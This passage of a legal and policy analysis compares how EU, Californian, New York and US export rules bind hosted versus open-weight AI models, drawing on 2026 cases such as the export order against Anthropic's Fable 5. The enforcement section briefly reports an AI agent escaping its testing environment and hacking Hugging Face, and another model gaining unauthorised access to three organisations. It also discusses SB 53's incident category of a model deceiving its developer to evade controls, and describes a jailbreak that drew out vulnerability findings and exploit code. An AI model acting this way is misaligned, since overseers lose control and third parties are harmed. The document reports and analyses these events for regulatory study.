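For the large model, the Act imposes the same duties on hosted and open-weight releases, except the duty to protect the weights, which the Code ends once they are published. The three formal exemptions apply to the small model. The imbalance that matters most for safety is in the last column, where a developer still has a duty but can no longer perform it properly.

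### Duties that lapse in practice

The Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. Publication removes the need for protection, since anyone can then download the weights for free. The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. An open release can therefore relax the security duties of other companies as well as those of its own developer.

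Monitoring continues after publication but is much weaker. Signatories that run their own model as part of a product must monitor it there. For copies elsewhere, the Code suggests methods such as searching software repositories and known malware, reading public forums, offering rewards for reported flaws and collecting complaints about licence breaches. These may uncover a popular altered version, but they will probably miss someone who uses a private copy to plan an attack.

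The duty to monitor could also end too early. Under the Code, the monitoring period lasts until the model is retired from the market. A developer that deletes a model's files from Hugging Face could argue that it has retired the model, even if thousands of people still run it.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer of a hosted model may find this out from its own records, but the developer of an open model may have to wait for a police or press report, or may never find out.

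The final report should analyse what the model produced and what inputs led to it. Chae and colleagues note that open-weight developers often cannot monitor what others do with their models, so they may have neither the outputs nor the inputs. The Code lets signatories record that they lack this information, so a developer can fully comply with this duty and still tell the AI Office very little.

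Withdrawal has the clearest limit, because the developer of an open model can remove only the copies it controls. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Code commits signatories to do so when the risk becomes unacceptable. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as a measure that aims to achieve their return or disablement. If the same reading applies to models, a developer could obey a recall order even if few copies were returned or disabled.

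Publishing a model's weights makes one of the Code's duties easier to meet. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and they can do this by publishing the weights. Researchers can then test the model without asking the developer's permission or worrying that it will close their accounts. They may find flaws that a company would have missed in a closed model.

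### An amendment that allows for open releases

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It also covers open-source systems, because the Act's open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not extend to the bans in Article 5.

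A provider breaks the ban if it intends the system for such material. It also breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this and correct misuse. The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, and filtering its output. A provider that keeps control of the system, for instance through a website, may also have to track and report misuse. If people get round the safeguards, the provider only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for its system, and the recitals mention open-source release as a factor to consider.

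The amendment therefore keeps a duty of prevention for everyone but softens the duty of correction for those who can do less. This is more realistic than requiring the publisher of an open model to repair copies it cannot reach, but a company that offers a tool through a web app may have to do more about the same misuse than one that gave the tool away. The law also does not specify whether installing a small add-on made by someone else counts as a significant modification. If it does, the publisher may escape responsibility even though the change was very easy to make.

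The amendment also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If another company builds a product on downloaded weights, a national authority will usually supervise the product, while the AI Office supervises the model. Investigating harm from an open model may therefore require more authorities to cooperate than investigating harm from a developer's own chatbot.

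### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some older open models are not yet fully subject to the rules.

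The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Zhang (张颖, 2026) reported in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* that more than 30 providers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that the Commission had not published the full list. Developers of open-weight models may well have been on it. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models, though their best-known ones are closed.

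Two incidents from the summer have received the most attention. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and asked for more. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies.

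Zhang explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. So a company whose model causes harm during testing can argue that its duties have not yet begun. It can no longer argue this once it has published the model's weights in the EU.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor use of their models. The developer of a hosted model can answer fully on all three. An open-weight developer could show who had evaluated its model, but could truthfully say that its duty to secure the weights had ended and that it could not see most of the model's use.

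Asked about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission had not publicly announced a fine, a recall or any other corrective order against a developer over published weights. This does not show that it favours open models, since its powers are only four months old and the summer's incidents involved companies that mainly offer closed ones.

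### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so neither of the two example models would be covered. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. People can modify and copy published weights, so the definition clearly includes an open release.

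A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments in the report. These duties are the same for hosted and open-weight models, and the developer can perform them before it uploads anything. The framework must describe how the company secures its unreleased weights, so this duty, like the one in the EU's Code, doesn't cover published weights.

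SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report:

- someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

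SB 53 gives the developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. Once the weights are public, theft is no longer an issue, and the developer's controls do not apply to a model on a private computer. The developer must still report catastrophic harm from an open model, but only if it discovers it. SB 53 does not require the developer to monitor for such harm or to recall the model. Fewer duties lapse under SB 53 than under the EU's rules, largely because SB 53 imposes fewer after release.

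New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53, with the same 10^26 threshold and a similar definition of deployment that covers published weights. The main difference for incidents is that developers will have a shorter deadline of 72 hours to report them, which will help little with private copies.

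The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have covered both hosted and open-weight models, and it would have applied before release, when an open-weight developer could still decide not to publish. The amendments replaced the ban with disclosure requirements.

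## Two US cases from 2026

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. When powerful new models worried the government in 2026, it turned to export law and voluntary agreements. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to block foreigners from using two hosted models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. In August the White House finished a plan for testing new models before release. The plan reportedly left out open-weight models.

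### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence for any export of the models and would face penalties if it disobeyed. The order did not cover American users or Anthropic's other models.

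Anthropic cut off American customers too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address shows roughly where a customer lives, but the order also applied to foreign nationals living in the US, such as a French student in Ohio.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never on this scale. The procedure is quick because it needs no public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have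 to (S&P Global, 2026).

The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, after the public had been without it for less than three weeks.

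One letter to one company ended all authorised use of Fable 5 in an evening, which shows that a government can stop a hosted model quickly. Whether the government was right to do so depends on a jailbreak that the two sides describe very differently.

### The disputed jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit that flaw.

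David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's. A source close to the company gave a different account from Sacks's in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said that officials first called without giving details and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

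Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did both. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.7-Code* (2026) reports that Moonshot put the weights of that coding model on Hugging Face on 12 June. If Anthropic tested this version, Commerce cut off a hosted model over abilities that were also available in a free download published the same day.

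However, Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 only on the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. Officials could reasonably have worried more about what else the method might unlock than about the flaws in the report. Anthropic responds that the method was narrow and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

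Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and the government has released little that outsiders can use to check its own. Kessler said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, but named CAISI when a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis. Officials may also have had another motive. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

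Anthropic trained a new classifier during the suspension, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Everyone who returned to Fable 5 in July got the new safeguard, whether they wanted it or not. Anthropic also keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

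Hosting made Anthropic easy to stop, but it may not explain why the government chose Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two were fighting over the label in court. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Deployment mode also cannot explain why the government treated OpenAI differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also hosted, but according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the government only asked OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners.

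### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law usually deals with things that leave the country. When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the servers, and only a prompt and an answer cross the border. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, examines whether that counts as an export.

Commerce's letter covered both sending the model abroad and "release of the model" to a foreign national. The second part draws on the deemed export rule. Under this rule, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a French engineer in Ohio has, in law, exported it to France. The dispute is therefore largely about what "release" means.

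The essay gives several reasons to doubt that using Fable 5 is a release:

- A user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.
- BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not release it, because it does not reveal the technology.
- BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.
- The rule on deemed exports leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

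The last point matters because the government's best argument is probably distillation. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access alone may transfer some of the model's abilities. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. But if sharing object code is not a release merely because someone could reconstruct the source code, it is hard to see why an ordinary chat should be one because someone could distill the model.

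Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another route. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer explaining how to build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify banning every foreigner from asking anything only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous requests from the rest, which is a disputed fact.

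The government's position has some support. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer's analysis, sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist for capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. But in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access from abroad. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access.

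The letter's legal references do not clarify much. One rule it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which leaves open what counts as an export.

The critics seem to have the better reading, based on the arguments made so far, but no court had ruled on the point when Commerce lifted the controls. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, had asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The suit lost much of its urgency when the controls ended a week later.

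The legal case for the order was weak. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but still obeyed it the same evening, because it had a known address, a large business and penalties to fear. This is a very clear example of "regulating the regulable", since the government could stop the model before anyone had settled whether the law allowed it to.

### How publication takes software outside export law

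Published weights are treated differently because US export regulations do not apply to published software. Under 15 CFR 734.7 (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), unclassified software or technology counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough.

An open-weight model on Hugging Face under the MIT licence easily fits this description because anyone can download it and pass it on, but a model whose licence forbids redistribution might not. A more permissive licence can therefore put a model further outside the government's reach, much as it can reduce a smaller model's duties under the EU's AI Act.

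The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have been able to use the same exclusion, since it covers widely disseminated software. That argument seems harder to win, because Fable 5's customers could buy answers from the model but never received the software or the right to pass it on.

The exclusion partly reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. There is also a practical reason for leaving open-weight models out of export controls. According to Reddie, nobody can contain their distribution after publication. Requiring licences for files already on thousands of foreign computers would achieve little.

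The exclusion has exceptions, though. Some published encryption software remains under export control, as do files for making certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, if someone posts the files online in a form ready for a computer-controlled machine tool. As of August 2026, the regulation had no such exception for AI weights.

The exclusion applies to software already made available, so weights that exist only on a developer's servers are not yet published. Before release, Commerce could try to send an American developer a letter. It could probably forbid the company to send the files privately to a foreign customer. It is less certain that Commerce could forbid the company to post them publicly, and the company would very likely object on free-speech grounds.

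### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

Commerce had written a general rule on AI weights 17 months before the Anthropic letter, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of any closed-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would normally refuse the licence for most destinations. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories were exempt if they kept the weights secure, but not for exports to places such as China. The rule also applied to closed models trained abroad on chips made with US technology.

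BIS said it was strict because people can easily copy weights and remove a model's safeguards, and because the files are hard to contain after even one leak. A terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's full abilities permanently.

Publication gives the weights to everyone at once, yet BIS required no licence for it. It gave several reasons:

- BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
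- The best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because they had used less computing power and partly because closed developers had better algorithms that they kept secret.
- Openness let small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and let small companies build products such as translation apps.
- Governments and independent researchers could examine open models for risks.

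BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks, and said the government would keep watching. This is a marginal-risk argument, and a reasonable one for January 2025. Publication is irreversible, but on this argument the open models of the time were not dangerous enough for that to matter.

The rule had no mechanism for ending the exemption if that changed, so a developer could have trained a far stronger model and published it without a licence before BIS amended the rule. The rule also required no licence for closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since there would be little reason to steal them. Each stronger open model would therefore have freed more closed models from control.

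The rule also placed no new restrictions on API access. An American company that had trained a model with 2 x 10^26 operations could have sold API access to a bank in Brazil, or published the weights for everyone in Brazil, without a licence under this rule. To send the bank a private copy of unpublished weights, the company would have needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse. The rule therefore restricted private transfers of weights, which are harder to reverse than hosted access but easier to contain than publication.

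BIS planned to enforce most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, saying it stifled innovation. Even if the rule had still applied in June 2026, it would not have kept foreigners off Fable 5, because Commerce had deliberately left hosted access unrestricted. Commerce later used a private letter to restrict that access.

### A similar order against GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3

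On 13 June, the day after the Anthropic letter, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, but only to subscribers to its coding service. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, dates the weights to 16 June, whereas Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Z.ai released the model under an MIT licence on 13 June. They see the release as the market's reply to the order. SemiAnalysis quotes the model card as promising "no regional limits". Z.ai may well have chosen that slogan with Anthropic's foreign customers in mind, but a model with 753 billion parameters takes more than a day to train, so Z.ai must have begun training it before the letter.

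Moonshot followed with a much larger model, Kimi K3. It unveiled the model on 16 July, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), and published the weights on 27 July, a date it had announced beforehand. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) carried a countdown to the release. The weights are 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

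For three days, GLM-5.2 was available only as a hosted model. An order to Z.ai in that period could have worked much as the order to Anthropic did. The US government could not have forced a company in Beijing to obey, but China's government could have. The table assumes that every company obeys any order it receives.

| | Fable 5 on 12 June | GLM-5.2 on 13–15 June | GLM-5.2 from 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
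| Who can receive the order | Anthropic | Z.ai | Z.ai, Hugging Face and known inference hosts |
| Current users | All lose access | All lose access | Customers of those companies lose access, but private copies keep working |
| New copies of the weights | None, as the weights are secret | None, if Z.ai cancels publication | Harder to find, but people can still share them |
| Repairing a safeguard | One repair covers every user | One repair covers every user | Each person with a copy decides whether to install it |

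An order after 16 June would still have had some effect. Hugging Face, an American company, would have had to remove the files, and customers of hosts that obeyed would have had to find another host. But BIS would have struggled to base such an order on export law, given the exclusion for published software, and anyone who already had the files could have ignored it.

Governments had even more notice with Kimi K3. Its weights were released on 27 July, 11 days after the launch, and governments knew the date in advance. After that, an order like the one Anthropic received could have closed Moonshot's own service, which the company could still monitor and correct, but it would not have affected the downloaded copies.

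The same would be true of an American model. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, Commerce's letter would have arrived three days too late. No US agency has tried to stop an open-weight release in this way, so this comparison is based on how the technology and the regulations work rather than on an actual attempt.

Restricting a hosted model may also push its users towards open ones. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, warns that overly strict controls lead buyers to look for substitutes and other countries to develop them. He says this has happened with technologies including night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to Japan's Sakana, which advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk. Such advertising shows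 what companies thought would attract customers, but it doesn't show how many left Anthropic. If many moved to open weights, the order would have shifted some use from a model the government could switch off to models it could not.

### The testing framework and its reported exemption

The government had started work on a more regular process shortly before the Anthropic letter. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on promoting advanced AI innovation and security. It directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also agree on "trusted partners" who could use a model early. The order avoided a licensing system, which Sacks had opposed because he thought it would let the biggest laboratories shape the rules in their favour.

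The White House finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Three people familiar with it told POLITICO that the reviews would look at cybersecurity risks, focus on the top models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also wrote that American open-weight models were reportedly exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the text. CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September.

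The evidence for this important exemption is thin, since the three people spoke anonymously and Hess may have relied on the same reporting. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell how it defines an open-weight model or whether the exemption ends above some level of capability. Z.ai offered a hosted version of GLM-5.2 a few days before releasing the weights. It is unclear whether an American company that did the same would have to submit the hosted version for review or could avoid review by promising to publish the weights.

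The framework is voluntary, so the exemption does not remove any legal duty. OpenAI could decline a review, and the developer of an open model could ask for one. But companies do face some pressure to cooperate. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After the June order, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards. BIS can credibly threaten to restrict a hosted model at any time, but the threat loses most of its force once a model's weights are public.

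The exemption therefore removes the review where its absence would be hardest to make up for later, because the 30 days before release may be the only time when testing an open-weight model can still change the outcome. By contrast, Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act favors early notice of open releases.

One argument for the exemption is that open models were weaker. POLITICO noted that they did not yet match the top American models, so officials may have expected reviews of them to find little new. The administration also wanted to avoid heavy rules that might make the United States lose its lead over China, and reviewing American open models would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3. But if the reason is that open models are weaker, the framework could exempt all models below a certain capability, hosted or open, roughly as the EU does with its systemic-risk threshold. A blanket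 exemption for open models would also cover the first American open-weight model to match the top models.

The White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies in late September, but it is unclear whether the accord or any later step changed the exemption. If the exemption still stands, an American developer can publish the weights of a new model without the review that the White House wants before OpenAI or Anthropic offers one as a service.

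## Theories of why law falls on identifiable providers

Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order because the US government could easily find and penalise it. This does not explain why the White House reportedly exempted open-weight models from its testing plan in August, since their developers are often just as easy to find. Law may bind hosted services more tightly for at least four reasons, which would lead to different rules: enforcing rules against scattered users may cost too much, it may be unfair to require people to do what they cannot, the US Constitution may protect publication, and governments may want open models to succeed.

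### The cost of enforcement

Legal scholars studied the cost problem long before AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who do not commit misconduct themselves, and are not its main beneficiaries, but might be able to prevent it. Examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Such a gatekeeper provides some support to the wrongdoer and can withhold it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the theory to the internet and quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing this kind of duty. They apply to AI roughly as follows:

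- **Practicable penalties cannot deter serious misconduct.** Anonymous users of downloaded weights meet this condition, because a fine does not frighten someone whom the police cannot identify.
- **Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to act.** This is only partly true of model providers. Anthropic built strong safeguards for Fable 5 without a law that required them, but a company also loses customers when its model refuses too much.
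- **Gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has.** The host of a closed model can refuse a request, but the user may then download an open model that will answer it.
- **The law can induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.** A host has the requests on its own servers. Someone who has only published weights has no such records.

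Kraakman also considered the burdens on innocent people. Anthropic's new classifier imposes such a burden when it blocks harmless coding requests. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that the traditional theory treats the people gatekeepers control as sources of misconduct and gives little weight to their rights. A duty to monitor chatbot conversations, for example, affects every user's privacy.

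Zittrain explains that Kraakman's gatekeepers can play different roles. A "bouncer" refuses to deal with people who seem bad by some simple test, and a "chaperone" watches and influences clients throughout a long relationship. The host of a model can do both, by checking customers' identities and by monitoring what they ask. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither for private copies, and can keep the model from criminals only by withholding it from everyone. A duty to withhold weights therefore burdens innocent users far more than a duty to close a few accounts.

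Gatekeeper theory fits AI companies imperfectly. Laidlaw notes that gatekeepers do not usually benefit from the misconduct they could prevent, whereas a model provider made the tool and may earn money each time someone uses it. Some of a provider's duties may therefore be justified without the theory, just as a car maker's duty to fit working brakes does not depend on how hard it is to catch bad drivers. Duties that do rest on the theory face a test set out in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017). Gatekeeper rules are worth having only if, combined with direct liability, they deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is difficult to show.

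Swire (1998), in *Of Elephants, Mice, and Privacy*, offered a simpler contrast between "elephants" and "mice". Swire (2005), in *Elephants and mice revisited*, describes elephants as large organisations with major operations in a country. They are powerful but cannot hide, so they will probably have to comply with its laws. Mice are small, mobile actors, such as pirate websites, that can reopen on another server or move abroad. Stopping one mouse is hard, and there are usually others.

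Swire's distinction between elephants and mice depends on an actor's size, how easily it can move or hide, and whether it has operations within the country's reach. Anthropic is an elephant in the United States. Someone who runs a modified model on a rented server under a false name is a mouse. Z.ai is an elephant in China, but the US government has much less power over it. Hugging Face is an elephant that distributes files to many mice. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

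Swire was explaining when law has an effect, not whom lawmakers choose to regulate. But lawmakers who expect rules for small, hard-to-find actors to fail will probably write rules for large, visible ones instead. This explanation predicts continuing duties for closed developers, large inference hosts and download sites, and few for private users. It also predicts duties for open-weight developers before they release a model, because few companies have the money and hardware to train a frontier model.

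Rules that bind whoever keeps control may encourage companies to give it up. Zittrain describes a 1995 case in which a New York court held the online service Prodigy to a publisher's standard of responsibility for defamation because it screened users' messages. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress later overrode the decision. An AI company could similarly avoid monitoring duties by publishing its weights and closing its service, though it would give away the product it had been selling.

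### Control and fairness

A rule can also be easy to enforce but unfair. Authorities could fine Z.ai every day until all private copies of GLM-5.3 were gone, but Z.ai cannot delete them. On the fairness view, a duty to monitor or withdraw a model makes sense only for someone who can carry it out.

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on AI regulation, uses cars to explain the idea in its title. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and bars can lose their licences. Each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision. Under the same approach, AI developers would have to test their models, hosts would have to monitor use, and users would be responsible for misuse. An inference host would have to close the account of a customer who was planning a cyberattack, even if another company had trained the model.

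Fairness and enforcement cost lead to different rules for private users. Someone who runs a model at home has complete control over it, so it is fair to hold them responsible even if the police will probably never find them. Criminal law already holds such users responsible. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, Executive Order 14409 directs the US attorney general to prioritise AI-enabled computer crimes under existing statutes. Those statutes apply whether the attacker used an API or a private copy.

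The fairness argument is weaker when developers have given up control by choice. If a developer knew it could never correct weights once they were published, that inability should not excuse publishing them carelessly. The essay notes that in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar didn't control the car, but it chose to serve the drink, just as a developer chooses to publish. The comparison isn't exact, because the bar can see its customer, while the developer usually doesn't know who will download the model.

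It can therefore be fair to excuse an open-weight developer from monitoring private copies, but not from testing the model before publication. The essay also allows for stronger steps, but argues that governments should only rarely block the publication of a model's weights or access to a closed model.

Lawmakers could also try to change what developers are able to do. Zittrain predicted in 2006 that as central services disappeared from file-sharing networks, regulators would turn to software developers and might ask them to make programs that the developers could recall or modify on users' machines. An AI model that needed its developer's permission to run would allow this, but users would lose much of the independence they want from open weights.

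### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech, but whether model weights count as speech is unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that lawmakers should build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights, whether or not courts eventually decide that weights are speech.

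*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues against general protection for weights because they function mainly as instructions for a machine. Programmers read source code and use it to express ideas to each other, but people learn little from reading a model's billions of numbers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

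An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite side, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. The essay does not conclude that AI is beyond regulation. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between. It argues that a chatbot's output is hard to understand as one human communicating with another, because a chatbot may offer an opinion about the Beatles that neither its maker nor its user holds. But it accepts that some laws on weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

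Rozenshtein's distinction seems more persuasive for most uses of weights, but it doesn't cover every case. A researcher may publish weights so that others can check a scientific claim, which makes the weights part of the evidence. A court could protect that researcher without recognising a general right to distribute weights.

A ban on publishing model weights would meet stronger objections than most business regulations because it could be a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it occurs. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. A rule that an API provider must report a serious cyberattack within 15 days does not stop anyone from publishing or reading anything. A duty to test a model before release falls between the two. It is easier to defend if the developer only has to disclose the results than if an official can then forbid publication.

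Hosted services may also have speech rights. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive what a model produces, and that companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and design guardrails. If courts accept this, they could strike down a law dictating which questions a chatbot must refuse, even though the law applies to a large business. Whether a rule is constitutional would then depend more on what it forbids than on whether the model is hosted or released as open weights.

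Licensing with speech protections could also conflict with the principle that an irreversible release needs stronger evidence of safety. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, submit to prompt court review and bear the burden of proof. If similar rules applied to weights, officials would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas under the evidence principle the developer would have to show that it was safe. Officials could probably do so for a model that reliably helped with biological weapons, but they would find it much harder if the evaluations were inconclusive.

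If the First Amendment explanation is right, American law will avoid bans and licences for publication but may allow disclosure rules. The export exclusion for published software fits this prediction, and so does SB 53, which requires developers to publish information about their models. The First Amendment cannot explain the reported August exemption, because a voluntary review does not forbid anyone to publish. It also cannot explain the exemptions in the EU's AI Act or China's decision to leave published weights out of its service rules.

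### Deliberate support for open models

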